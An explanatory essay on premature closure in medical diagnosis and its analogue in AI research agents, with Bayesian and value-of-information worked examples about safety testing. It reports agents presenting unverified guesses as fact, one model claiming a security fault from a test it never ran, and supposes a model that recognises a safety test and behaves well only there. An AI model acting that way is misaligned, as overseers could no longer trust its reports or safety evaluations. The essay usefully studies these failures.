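# Premature closure when AI systems automate scientific and alignment research

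## What is premature closure, and how could an AI researcher commit it?

Premature closure is a diagnostic error in which a doctor accepts an explanation for a patient's illness and stops considering reasonable alternatives before the evidence justifies it. Mark Graber and colleagues found in 2005 that it was the most common cognitive fault behind the diagnostic errors they examined. Anyone who infers a cause from incomplete evidence can make the same error, including AI systems, which now plan experiments, interpret the results and write up explanations. Some of that work is on AI safety, where a wrong explanation could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

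*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a typical case. A previously healthy 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain that looked like cancer or infection, but a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and sent him home when his symptoms improved.

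He felt well for the next month, but repeated MRI scans showed the masses growing. Nobody reconsidered the diagnosis of vasculitis, which had been provisional but had gradually become certain in the clinicians' minds and in the chart. Four months after his first visit, he returned disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

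Newman-Toker does not fault the first diagnosis. Vasculitis accounted for all the recent symptoms, and it can cause strokes, so treating it at once was reasonable. The problem arose with the later evidence. Steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so the man would probably have felt better with either disease. Vasculitis can resist treatment, so the growing masses did not prove cancer, but they were reason enough to reconsider it and repeat the biopsy.

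Doctors call that list of rival explanations still under consideration the differential diagnosis, or differential. A discriminating test is an observation that the rival explanations predict differently. The scans came much closer to being a discriminating test than the relief of symptoms did.

### Related errors

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines premature closure as early acceptance of a hypothesis followed by "curtailed consideration of alternatives". Both conditions are necessary, so a doctor who treats a likely disease but keeps watching for signs of another has not committed it. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the error as taking a working diagnosis for a final one. Every doctor has to stop investigating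 at some point, because further tests take time and money and can do harm, so closure is an error only when it comes too early.

*Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, Mandell's entry in a reference manual for clinicians, gives the example of a woman with a long history of migraine who arrives with a severe headache. The doctor assumes it is another migraine and doesn't check for other causes, but the woman is bleeding around the brain.

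Anchoring is clinging to a first impression as contrary evidence comes in. Mandell's example is a man with stomach pain and a history of pancreatitis from alcohol. He says he has not drunk for years, and his pancreatic enzymes are normal. His doctors assume that he is lying and that the laboratory made a mistake, and they miss an ulcer. They already had the contrary evidence, whereas in the migraine case nobody had collected it. Confirmation bias is paying selective attention to evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a doctor who suspects a heart attack dwells on the parts of the patient's story that fit and passes over normal heart tracings and blood tests.

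"Satisfaction of search" is mainly a problem for people who read scans. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes it as the tendency to stop looking for further abnormalities after finding a probable diagnosis. Even if that diagnosis is correct, a second abnormality on the same scan may go unreported.

These errors overlap in practice. A doctor who starts from a wrong impression has to adjust away from it, and *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes how premature closure can cut that adjustment short or confirmation bias can distort it. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, say that anchoring affects the initial weighting of information and confirmation bias affects the later search for evidence, but note that both can produce the same wrong diagnosis.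 UCSF CODEX lists anchoring and premature closure in a single row of its table of biases. Al Essa and colleagues regard premature closure as a consequence of confidence in an early hypothesis rather than a bias, and they blame the misleading information that led to the hypothesis.

For AI systems, it is simplest to treat premature closure as a pattern in the record and leave the psychology aside. A reader of a chart or a computer log can often see whether somebody settled on an explanation and whether they examined any others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems. An annotator marks premature closure when a model had the chance to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definitive cause. For example,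 a model might attribute a fault to high memory usage and never consider the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts.

### From diagnosis to research

Diagnosis and research follow much the same cycle. According to *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning*, clinicians generate plausible explanations, work out what they should find if each were correct, and test for those findings. Then they keep, revise or discard the explanations, and start again if necessary. *Strategies in Abduction* adds that doctors also have to decide when to generate new hypotheses and when to stop.

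The table compares the vasculitis case with a hypothetical AI study in which a language model gives fewer false answers after a change in its training.

| Diagnosis | Research |
|---|---|
| Symptom: headache, trouble finding words | Anomaly: false answers become rarer |
| Differential: vasculitis, tumour, infection | Rival hypotheses: the model has become more honest; it declines more questions; its training data contained the test questions |
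| Test: biopsy, follow-up scan | Experiment: count the declined questions; write new ones |
| Diagnosis: "vasculitis" in the chart | Published explanation: "the training made the model more honest" |

If the researchers run the original test again and false answers are even rarer, they still can't tell which hypothesis is right, because all three predict that result. The doctors had the same problem when their patient felt better on steroids. Counting the declined questions and writing new test questions would help to tell the hypotheses apart.

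The analogy is weakest at the differential, because a researcher may face a cause that nobody has described. A doctor is usually looking for one disease among many that textbooks already describe, and UCSF CODEX calls diagnosis a "classification process". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. A physicist in 1870 could not have reached the right answer by checking the known alternatives, because nobody had yet proposed special relativity.

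A differential in research therefore needs a catch-all hypothesis, which is that the true explanation is one nobody has listed yet. Philosophers disagree about how much weight it deserves. Kyle Stanford holds that scientists are unlikely to think of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. Critics reply that the scientific community may still think of alternatives that individual scientists miss. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds two answers to that criticism inadequate. But the criticism relies on scientists thinking differently from one another, so it would be less reassuring if copies of a single AI model did most of the thinking.

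### What works and why it works

The man with the brain tumour did feel better on steroids, but his doctors were wrong about why. Research papers often contain the same two kinds of claim, that something works and why it works, and good evidence for the first can be poor evidence for the second. An unwarranted mechanism is a causal explanation stated as established although the evidence does not distinguish it from rival explanations. Stating it that way is a mistake even if the explanation turns out to be true.

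Correlations are a familiar case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between children playing violent video games and being aggressive in the playground. A third factor, such as bullying or parental neglect, could cause both, so the correlation alone does not show that the games cause the aggression.

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) describes an AI system making this mistake. Eulig gave a coding agent a simulated particle detector and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish muons from electrons. In three of the five runs where the agent got no hint about what to measure, it devised a measure that separated the particles well at ten metres, and it attributed the separation to a sharper early burst of light from electrons. The agent's own data contradicted this. On average,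 37% of a muon event's photons arrived within a nanosecond of the first one, compared with 17% for an electron event. The measure actually depended on the number of photons in each event, and the separation disappeared by 25 metres. Because the explanation was wrong, it couldn't be used to predict where the method would fail. Eulig therefore wants evaluators to give separate scores for the result, the explanation and the agent's honesty about its limits.

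Research on premature closure has a similar problem. Al Essa and colleagues gave medical students written cases, some with a misleading detail near the beginning. With the early misleading detail, accuracy fell from 27% to 11% and the students spent less time per word, which fits premature closure. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, accepts the effect but doubts that the explanation is settled, because the misleading detail was genuine clinical information and would also have shifted a purely rational calculation of probabilities towards the wrong disease. Whether the detail came early or late would not affect such a calculation, but accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between those two conditions. Al Essa and colleagues themselves say that shorter reading time "does not uniquely identify premature closure".

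Such cases are usually missing an experiment. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) makes this point about AI-assisted data analysis, arguing that neither a fluent explanation nor a significant result on one dataset verifies a claim. It recommends that AI systems spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail.

### Research by AI agents

A research agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments, reads the results and writes them up with little human help. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. The agent had its own computer, a research log and subagents it could delegate work to. It was given six days and $3,000 of model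 use to answer the central question of a paper that was not yet public.

One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods. It tested the first, got some basic positive results and disregarded the other hypotheses, ending its exploration after five hours. This is close to Mandell's description of the doctor who makes a quick diagnosis and stops collecting data, although choosing a method is not quite the same as accepting an explanation, and the study covered only two research questions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions from nine research agents and found that agents sometimes accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence, which is closer to the example of the ignored MRI scans.

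Calibration is how closely a researcher's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated researcher makes with 90% confidence are correct. When the evidence does not support an answer, the right response may be abstention, or declining to give one. Overstatement means presenting something as established when the evidence only suggests it. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the results of a search for failures in 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 by its staff. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In a rarer kind of failure, the model reported a security fault based on a test it had never run. When a user questioned this, the model wrote that "we never looked". In September Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, still "often states easy-to-check guesses as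 facts".

How easily anyone catches such errors depends on the task. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a held-out test, which the agent doesn't see until it has finished the work. A fuzzy task depends on judgement that reasonable experts may contest, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. Automated alignment research, in which AI agents work on making AI systems behave as intended, includes many tasks of both kinds. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about the fuzzy ones. Developers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to draw inferences from indirect tests. They then combine many such inferences into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe.

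### Closing a question in the negative

Rejecting an idea too early is also premature closure. Newman-Toker cites a study in which CT scans detected only 16% of strokes caused by a blocked artery. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of such a stroke at 50%, and the CT scan is clear. Even if CT never gave false positives, the probability should fall only to about 46% (0.42 divided by 0.92), so a doctor who then rules out stroke does so on almost no evidence.

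The other agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied made a similar mistake. It had to design a detector that would warn when the data fed to a certain kind of prediction model changed in character. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signals would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own automated review also objected that failure with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage".

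Safety testing is often meant to show that a model does not misbehave. How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on how often the test would catch misbehaviour when it is present.

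## When does stopping an inquiry count as premature?

A developer who wants more reassurance after one clean result can always run another test, but at some point somebody has to stop testing and decide. The outcome doesn't settle whether they stopped too early, because a researcher can stop at a sensible point and be unlucky, or stop carelessly and guess right.

In decision theory, stopping is premature when the expected value of another test, judged only by what the researcher could have known at the time, outweighs the time and other resources it would take. A test has value in this sense only if at least one of its possible results would change what the researcher does. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug whatever a blood test showed gains nothing from ordering the test.

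Applying the standard takes two calculations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation in the light of new evidence. Take the explanation's probability before the evidence, which is its prior, and multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Then do the same for every other explanation on the list, and divide the first product by the sum of them all:

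P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E | H₂) + …]

Here H₁, H₂ and so on are the explanations, E is the evidence, and P(H₁ | E) is the probability of H₁ given E. The denominator includes every explanation on the list, so leaving one out raises the probability of all the others.

The other calculation is the value of information, which is how much the researcher can expect to save by seeing a result before deciding:

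value of a test = expected cost of the best decision now − expected cost of the best decision after the result

The last term is an average over the possible results, with each weighted by its probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model misbehaves less often on a safety test after its developers change its training. The training may have made the model less inclined to misbehave anywhere. The model may instead have learned to recognise the test and behave well only there. The scoring software may have a fault and miss some of the misbehaviour. The catch-all hypothesis is that the cause is something the developers haven't listed. The developers could also run a test disguised as ordinary use. The table gives illustrative probabilities.

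| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the observed drop | Probability after the drop, full list | Probability after the drop, short list | Chance of passing the disguised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed disposition | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Recognition of the test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | not listed | 0.2 |
| Scoring fault | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| Something unlisted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 | not listed | 0.5 |

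With the full list of explanations, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.4, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, which add up to 0.72. The probability of a changed disposition is therefore 0.4 / 0.72, or 0.56, barely higher than the prior of 0.5, because recognition and a scoring fault predict the drop just as well.

If the developers never thought of recognition and left out the catch-all, the two remaining explanations share all the probability in the same five-to-one ratio, so a changed disposition has a probability of 0.83. It would have had that probability before anyone ran the test, so the drop in misbehaviour did not raise it.

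The developers must decide whether to accept that the model's disposition has changed. If they wrongly accept this, they might release a model that misbehaves outside the test, and if they wrongly decline, they might abandon training that works. Suppose the first error is twice as bad as the second. Accepting then does less expected harm only if the probability that the disposition has changed is above two-thirds.

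With the full list, accepting at once has an expected loss of 0.44 × 2, or about 0.89, and declining has an expected loss of 0.56, so the developers should decline unless they can learn more. The model has a 0.69 chance of passing the disguised test. A pass would raise the probability of a changed disposition to 0.73, and they would accept with an expected loss of 0.55. A failure would lower it to 0.18, and they would decline with an expected loss of 0.18. The average over both results is 0.43, which is about 0.12 lower than the expected loss from declining now, so the developers should run the test if doing so adds a loss of less than 0.12.

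With the short list, they would accept at once, at an expected loss of 0.33. Passing the disguised test would raise their confidence slightly, and failing it would lower their confidence only to 0.71, still above the two-thirds needed to accept. They would accept either way, so the test has no value to them and stopping looks rational. A reviewer who checked their arithmetic would find no mistake. But under the probabilities on the full list, accepting at once has an expected loss of 0.89, about twice that of testing first.

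Keeping either missing entry would have prevented this. If the developers had left out only the catch-all, the test would have been worth 0.26. If they had left out only recognition and kept the catch-all at its original weight relative to the others, it would have been worth 0.13. They could have overlooked recognition without any loss if they had moved its probability into the catch-all and adjusted the catch-all's predictions to match.

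The standard is limited because it counts only the value of the next test. With the short list, two independent disguised tests would be worth a little (0.005), because two failures would change the decision even though one would not. Statistical stopping rules for agents can account for many future tests, but they also require someone to list the hypotheses first.

### Do people allow for what is missing?

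Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes, to estimate the risks of things like nuclear waste stores. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes a 1978 study in which they asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the causes on a fault tree. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

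The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems". Students with a pruned tree should have given that category the same 7.8% plus the shares of the missing branches. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
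|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the probability of the omitted causes went to the causes still listed. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

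The students might reasonably have assumed that a printed diagram would include the most important causes. That explanation fits the mechanics less well, because they knew from their own work how often ignition systems fail. But there were few mechanics, and expertise may help more than their results suggest. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by pruning, although they still didn't fully adjust for it.

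One possible cause is that people find it hard to give weight to what they can't call to mind. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes another, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. "All other problems" would then start at one-seventh on the full tree and only one-quarter on the pruned tree, where it has far more to cover. In those studies too, people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but leading experts in decision analysis were still prone to it.

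Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On the short list, "none of the above" included those three diseases, but the doctors gave it only 50% on average. Doctors with the long list gave the three diseases and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

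People seem to overestimate the probability of an outcome when its alternatives are lumped together without being named. The researchers described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average answers added up to 164%. But when medical students judged the man's chances of either surviving his hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, or 99% together. If people simply exaggerated the probability of whatever they were asked about, this total should also have exceeded 100%.

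A final experiment tested whether the list affects what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described to 148 medical students a woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease, who had a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. They named only sinusitis as an example for half the students, and added four conditions inside the skull, including infection and bleeding, for the other half. A CT scan of the head was recommended by 20% of the students who read the short list and 32% of those who read the long one.

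This is the closest real case to the worked example, because the patient was the same and only the list differed. The experiment does not show which group made better decisions, since a long list of rare diseases could also lead to needless scans. Some students may have taken the extra diagnoses as a hint. The researchers accept that hints could have contributed to their results, but note that the physicians who judged the heart attack knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

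### Unconceived alternatives

The mechanics and the doctors could have named the missing causes if prompted, but scientists may be missing explanations that nobody could name yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this worry to John Stuart Mill and the physicist Pierre Duhem. Foucault's experiment on the speed of light in air and water favoured the theory that light is a wave over the theory that it is a stream of particles. Duhem asked why light could not be something else. A test that discriminates between the explanations on a list can't show that the list is complete.

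Kyle Stanford turned the worry into an argument from history. Scientists often reason by elimination, ruling out all the explanations but one and accepting the one that is left. As Magnus (2009) reconstructs the argument in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, it has three steps:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite theories, even when those theories were successful.
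2. Scientists today are therefore failing to conceive of alternatives to their own successful theories.
3. So nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

Stanford mainly targets theories about things remote from everyday experience, such as the constitution of matter or the distant history of the Earth. He accepts that elimination sometimes works. Magnus gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with only five possible suspects. If the evidence clears four, the fifth did it.

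Magnus replies that the argument can work against particular theories but not against science in general. A rival that nobody has thought of undermines a theory only if present evidence supports the rival equally well. In 1785 physicists had observed only objects moving far too slowly to reveal the effects that Einstein's special relativity predicts. Those observations were compatible with relativity, but by the standards of the time a physicist who heard of it could have dismissed it as a sceptical fantasy, as people today dismiss the idea that they live in a computer simulation. Magnus thinks that if scientists had to take seriously everything that might one day become plausible, they could not claim to know anything.

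This is a good defence of physicists who believed Newton, but it is less useful to anyone making a high-stakes decision, because the physicists of 1785 would still have been wrong about objects moving near the speed of light. Philip Kitcher's answer to such worries has the same weakness. He tells the sceptic to "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Developers with the short list could say the same, and would then accept a changed disposition without running the disguised test.

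Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, offers a more useful reply, which is to ask how hard anyone has looked. Let *a* be the probability, before any search, that a theory has no serious rival, and let *f* be the probability that the search would have found a rival if there was one. If the search finds nothing, then:

P(no rival | none found) = 1 / [1 + (1 − f) × (1/a − 1)]

Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and a search finds no rival. If the search had a 10% chance of finding a rival that exists, the probability that there is none rises only to 0.53. If it had a 90% chance, the probability rises to 0.91. Dellsén argues that *f* depends on factors such as how long scientists have accepted the theory and how their community is organised. By that measure, we can give the catch-all a low probability if rival groups have attacked an explanation for decades, but not if the explanation is a week-old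 account of why a new training method worked, however well it fits the data.

### The prior of the catch-all hypothesis

Dellsén's formula still needs a value for *a*, and no formula supplies one. Bayes' rule only revises existing priors. Developers can base the prior for a scoring fault on how often their scoring software has failed before, but they have no such record for causes that nobody has identified. Giving every entry on the list equal probability doesn't help either, because the catch-all's share would then depend only on how finely somebody had divided up the other explanations. It would get a quarter of the probability on a list of four and a tenth on a list of ten.

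The catch-all's predictions are just as hard to determine. The worked example assumes that an unlisted cause would produce the observed drop with probability 0.4, but nobody can calculate how likely the drop would be under an unknown explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Rowbottom quotes in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, called this question "utterly intractable" because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science.

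Salmon proposed comparing only the explanations that people have thought of. In the example, a changed disposition is five times as probable as a scoring fault on both lists, so anyone choosing between those two can ignore the catch-all. But the developers need to know whether the probability of a changed disposition is above two-thirds, and they can't work that out from the ratio alone. Rowbottom similarly objects that a scientific theory can be better confirmed than its known rivals without being likely to be near the truth.

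Statisticians have argued over whether to leave the catch-all out and add new explanations as people think of them. In a discussion reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Dennis Lindley held that probabilities apply only to the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if somebody arrives with a brilliant new one, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that this was inconsistent, because the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and more than zero the next. Including a catch-all from the start avoids the inconsistency. When somebody thinks of a new explanation, its probability comes out of the catch-all's, and the probabilities of the older explanations stay in the same ratios to one another.

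The developers still have to judge the size of the catch-all, but they can check how much their decision depends on it. Suppose they keep the three named explanations in the ratio 5:2:1 and vary the catch-all's prior. At zero, the disguised test is worth 0.26, and at 0.2 it is worth 0.12. Above about 0.34 it is worth nothing, because even a pass would leave the probability of a changed disposition below two-thirds. In that case the developers should not accept the explanation, and should either design a better test or look for causes they haven't thought of.

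## What have studies of doctors found about premature closure?

The best-known evidence on how often doctors settle on a diagnosis too early comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which reviewed 100 diagnostic errors in the care of adults. The cases came from voluntary reports, quality assurance work, and autopsies that contradicted the doctors' diagnosis. Ninety involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths.

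For each case, the researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to the error. In seven cases they blamed nobody. In the other 93 they found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Faults in the system, such as poor communication and inefficient processes, played a part in 65% of the cases, and faults in doctors' thinking played a part in 74%. Nearly half the cases involved both.

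The doctors' thinking went wrong most often when they put the information together. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

We can't use this count to estimate how common premature closure is in ordinary practice, because the cases were not a random sample. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, point out that reviews of patients' charts find different errors from those patients report. An error that leads to an autopsy is also more likely to be included in a collection like this than one the patient recovers from.

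Studying only errors also can't show whether premature closure makes them more likely. Suppose that doctors stop at their first idea in 60% of all cases, and that this has no effect on whether they are right. A reviewer who looks only at errors will still find premature closure in 60% of them. To learn whether it does harm, researchers have to examine correct diagnoses as well. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, make this criticism of several studies, including Graber's.

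Reviewers may also see that a doctor stopped too soon but not why. In one of Graber's cases, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient with a high white blood cell count. The count was stable, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers treated this as a flaw in reasoning because the doctor gave one finding too much weight. But a doctor who had heard of the disorder might not have known that it could look like this. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) raise this possibility in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, and note that Graber's team attributed only about 3% of the errors to gaps in knowledge.

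### Hindsight in the review of errors

People who know how a case turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome looked beforehand. Reviewers of medical errors are especially exposed to this hindsight bias because they usually start from the outcome. Graber's definition of a diagnostic error, which Zwaan and Singh reproduce, relies on "the eventual appreciation of more definitive information".

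Zwaan and Singh describe a case that divided opinion at a meeting of 21 experts. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction, but talked it over with her and suggested trying a constipation medicine first to spare her a CT scan. The medicine did not work, and she came back the next day. A scan then showed an obstruction that needed surgery.

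If she had only been constipated, most people would have called the doctor's decision good practice. Whether the decision was an error depends on how likely an obstruction looked on the first day and how dangerous a day's delay would be, because these determine whether another test is worth doing. A reviewer has to estimate both while already knowing the diagnosis.

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues measured how much a case's outcome affects which biases physicians see in it. They gave 37 physicians eight cases and a list of biases, and asked which ones each case showed. The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew more about the subject than most doctors. Half the cases had an outcome that implied the diagnosis was right, and half had one that implied it was wrong.

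The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was little better than chance, with scores for individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The cases were deliberately ambiguous, and reviewers might agree more about blatant errors. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any count of biases made by people who knew the diagnosis was wrong. People who label premature closure in an AI agent's logs could make the same mistake, so they would do better to read the logs before learning whether the agent's conclusion was correct.

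### Watching closure happen

Al Essa and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether misleading information causes errors through premature closure or by setting up a competition between diagnoses. They decided in advance which cases would contain misleading information and recorded what people did before answering. People should spend less time on the rest of the case if they close prematurely, but more if diagnoses are competing.

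Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Each student saw four cases with a misleading detail at the beginning, four with one at the end and four with none, and different students saw different versions of each case. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with abdominal pain had signs of cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. The misleading detail was that he had had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and the researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error suggested by that detail.

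The students read the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens, and the software timed them. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

| Position of the misleading detail | Average accuracy | Share of diagnoses that matched the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
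| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

Only the early detail reduced reading time by a statistically significant amount, about 11%. The largest drop was in the physical examination, where the students spent 16% less time per word. This counts against the idea that diagnoses compete when the detail comes early.

Reading time can distinguish between those two accounts, but it can't separate premature closure from confirmation bias, because a student who reads on only to confirm a first idea may also read faster. Al Essa and colleagues accept this. They also warn that experienced doctors might respond differently from students, although earlier studies of residents (doctors in specialist training) found similar effects on accuracy. They told the students to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which could have encouraged the behaviour they wanted to measure.

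The late detail misled the students almost as often as the early one but did not significantly reduce their reading time, so faster reading can't explain most of the harm that misleading details did. The researchers also compared averages between conditions and did not report whether the students who read fastest were the ones who went wrong.

*Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), an earlier experiment of the same kind, had 72 residents diagnose simple and complex cases. In the complex ones, they were right 43% of the time with no misleading detail, 36% with one at the end and 18% with one at the beginning. Norman's objection, that the misleading details were real evidence, can't explain the difference between the two positions, because the information was the same in both. The extra errors must have come from how the residents handled it.

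In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) found another departure from rational calculation. Adding findings that were typical of a disease but did not distinguish it from its rivals nearly tripled the odds that residents would diagnose that disease, although such findings should not have changed anyone's mind.

So misleading information can do more damage than its value as evidence warrants, but doctors who are misled don't reliably read faster. Staal and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 residents as they diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was wrong half the time. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 57% to 20%. Residents who got the case wrong after a wrong suggestion took 71 seconds on average, about the same as residents who had received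 a correct one.

The residents who overcame a wrong suggestion took 86 seconds and looked longer at the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis. They may have succeeded because they kept considering alternatives, or because they already knew which findings mattered and that knowledge made them stop and think.

### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge?

Researchers have argued for years about why doctors misdiagnose patients. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, holds that the doctors usually know enough medicine but fail to use it because of biases in their thinking. Geoffrey Norman, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede put more weight on missing knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases. The answer affects what medical schools should teach, and Norman sees little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise biases reduces their errors.

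In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) examined 30 serious misdiagnoses from two emergency departments. They questioned the doctors in depth about their thinking and about conditions at the time, such as fatigue. They identified 168 instances of bias, including anchoring in 16 cases and premature closure in 10. Anchoring usually appeared near the start of a case and premature closure later. They suspect that one bias often leads to others.

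The researchers found definite gaps in doctors' knowledge in only five cases. For example, one trainee did not seem to know that a normal chest X-ray cannot rule out a blood clot in the lung. More often, the researchers thought, doctors failed to consider a disease whose features they knew well.

This study has the same weaknesses as Graber's. The reviewers knew that every diagnosis had been wrong, and they had no correct diagnoses for comparison. Croskerry and Campbell reply that people also learn through hindsight, and that it doesn't have to distort a careful, informed review. They concede that nobody can observe a bias directly, and describe all the biases they found as "probable".

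The result also depends on who reviews the cases. When 24 residents presented their own cases in *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 11 of them (46%) named gaps in knowledge as a contributing factor, compared with 17% in Croskerry and Campbell's review. This fits Croskerry and Campbell's view that doctors who make a mistake are too quick to conclude that they didn't know enough.

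Croskerry and Campbell distrust experiments with written cases, which leave out the interruptions, tiredness and irrelevant information of a real emergency department. But one large study of real patients supports the idea that first impressions mislead doctors. In *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. According to UCLA Health, the sample was 108,000 patients in the Veterans Affairs system between 2011 and 2018. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot in the lung.

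When the note from the initial check-in mentioned heart failure, doctors were a third less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) than when it gave a broader reason such as "shortness of breath". Yet both groups of patients had equal rates of pulmonary embolism within 30 days, which suggests that mentioning heart failure delayed some diagnoses. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, because what a doctor knows about blood clots doesn't change with the wording of a note.

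But nobody assigned the notes at random. A nurse may have written "heart failure" because the patient looked like a typical case, which would have given the doctor a good reason to test less. JournalFeed, a digest of medical research, also points out that 43.6% of one group had previously entered hospital with worsening heart failure, compared with 25.5% of the other.

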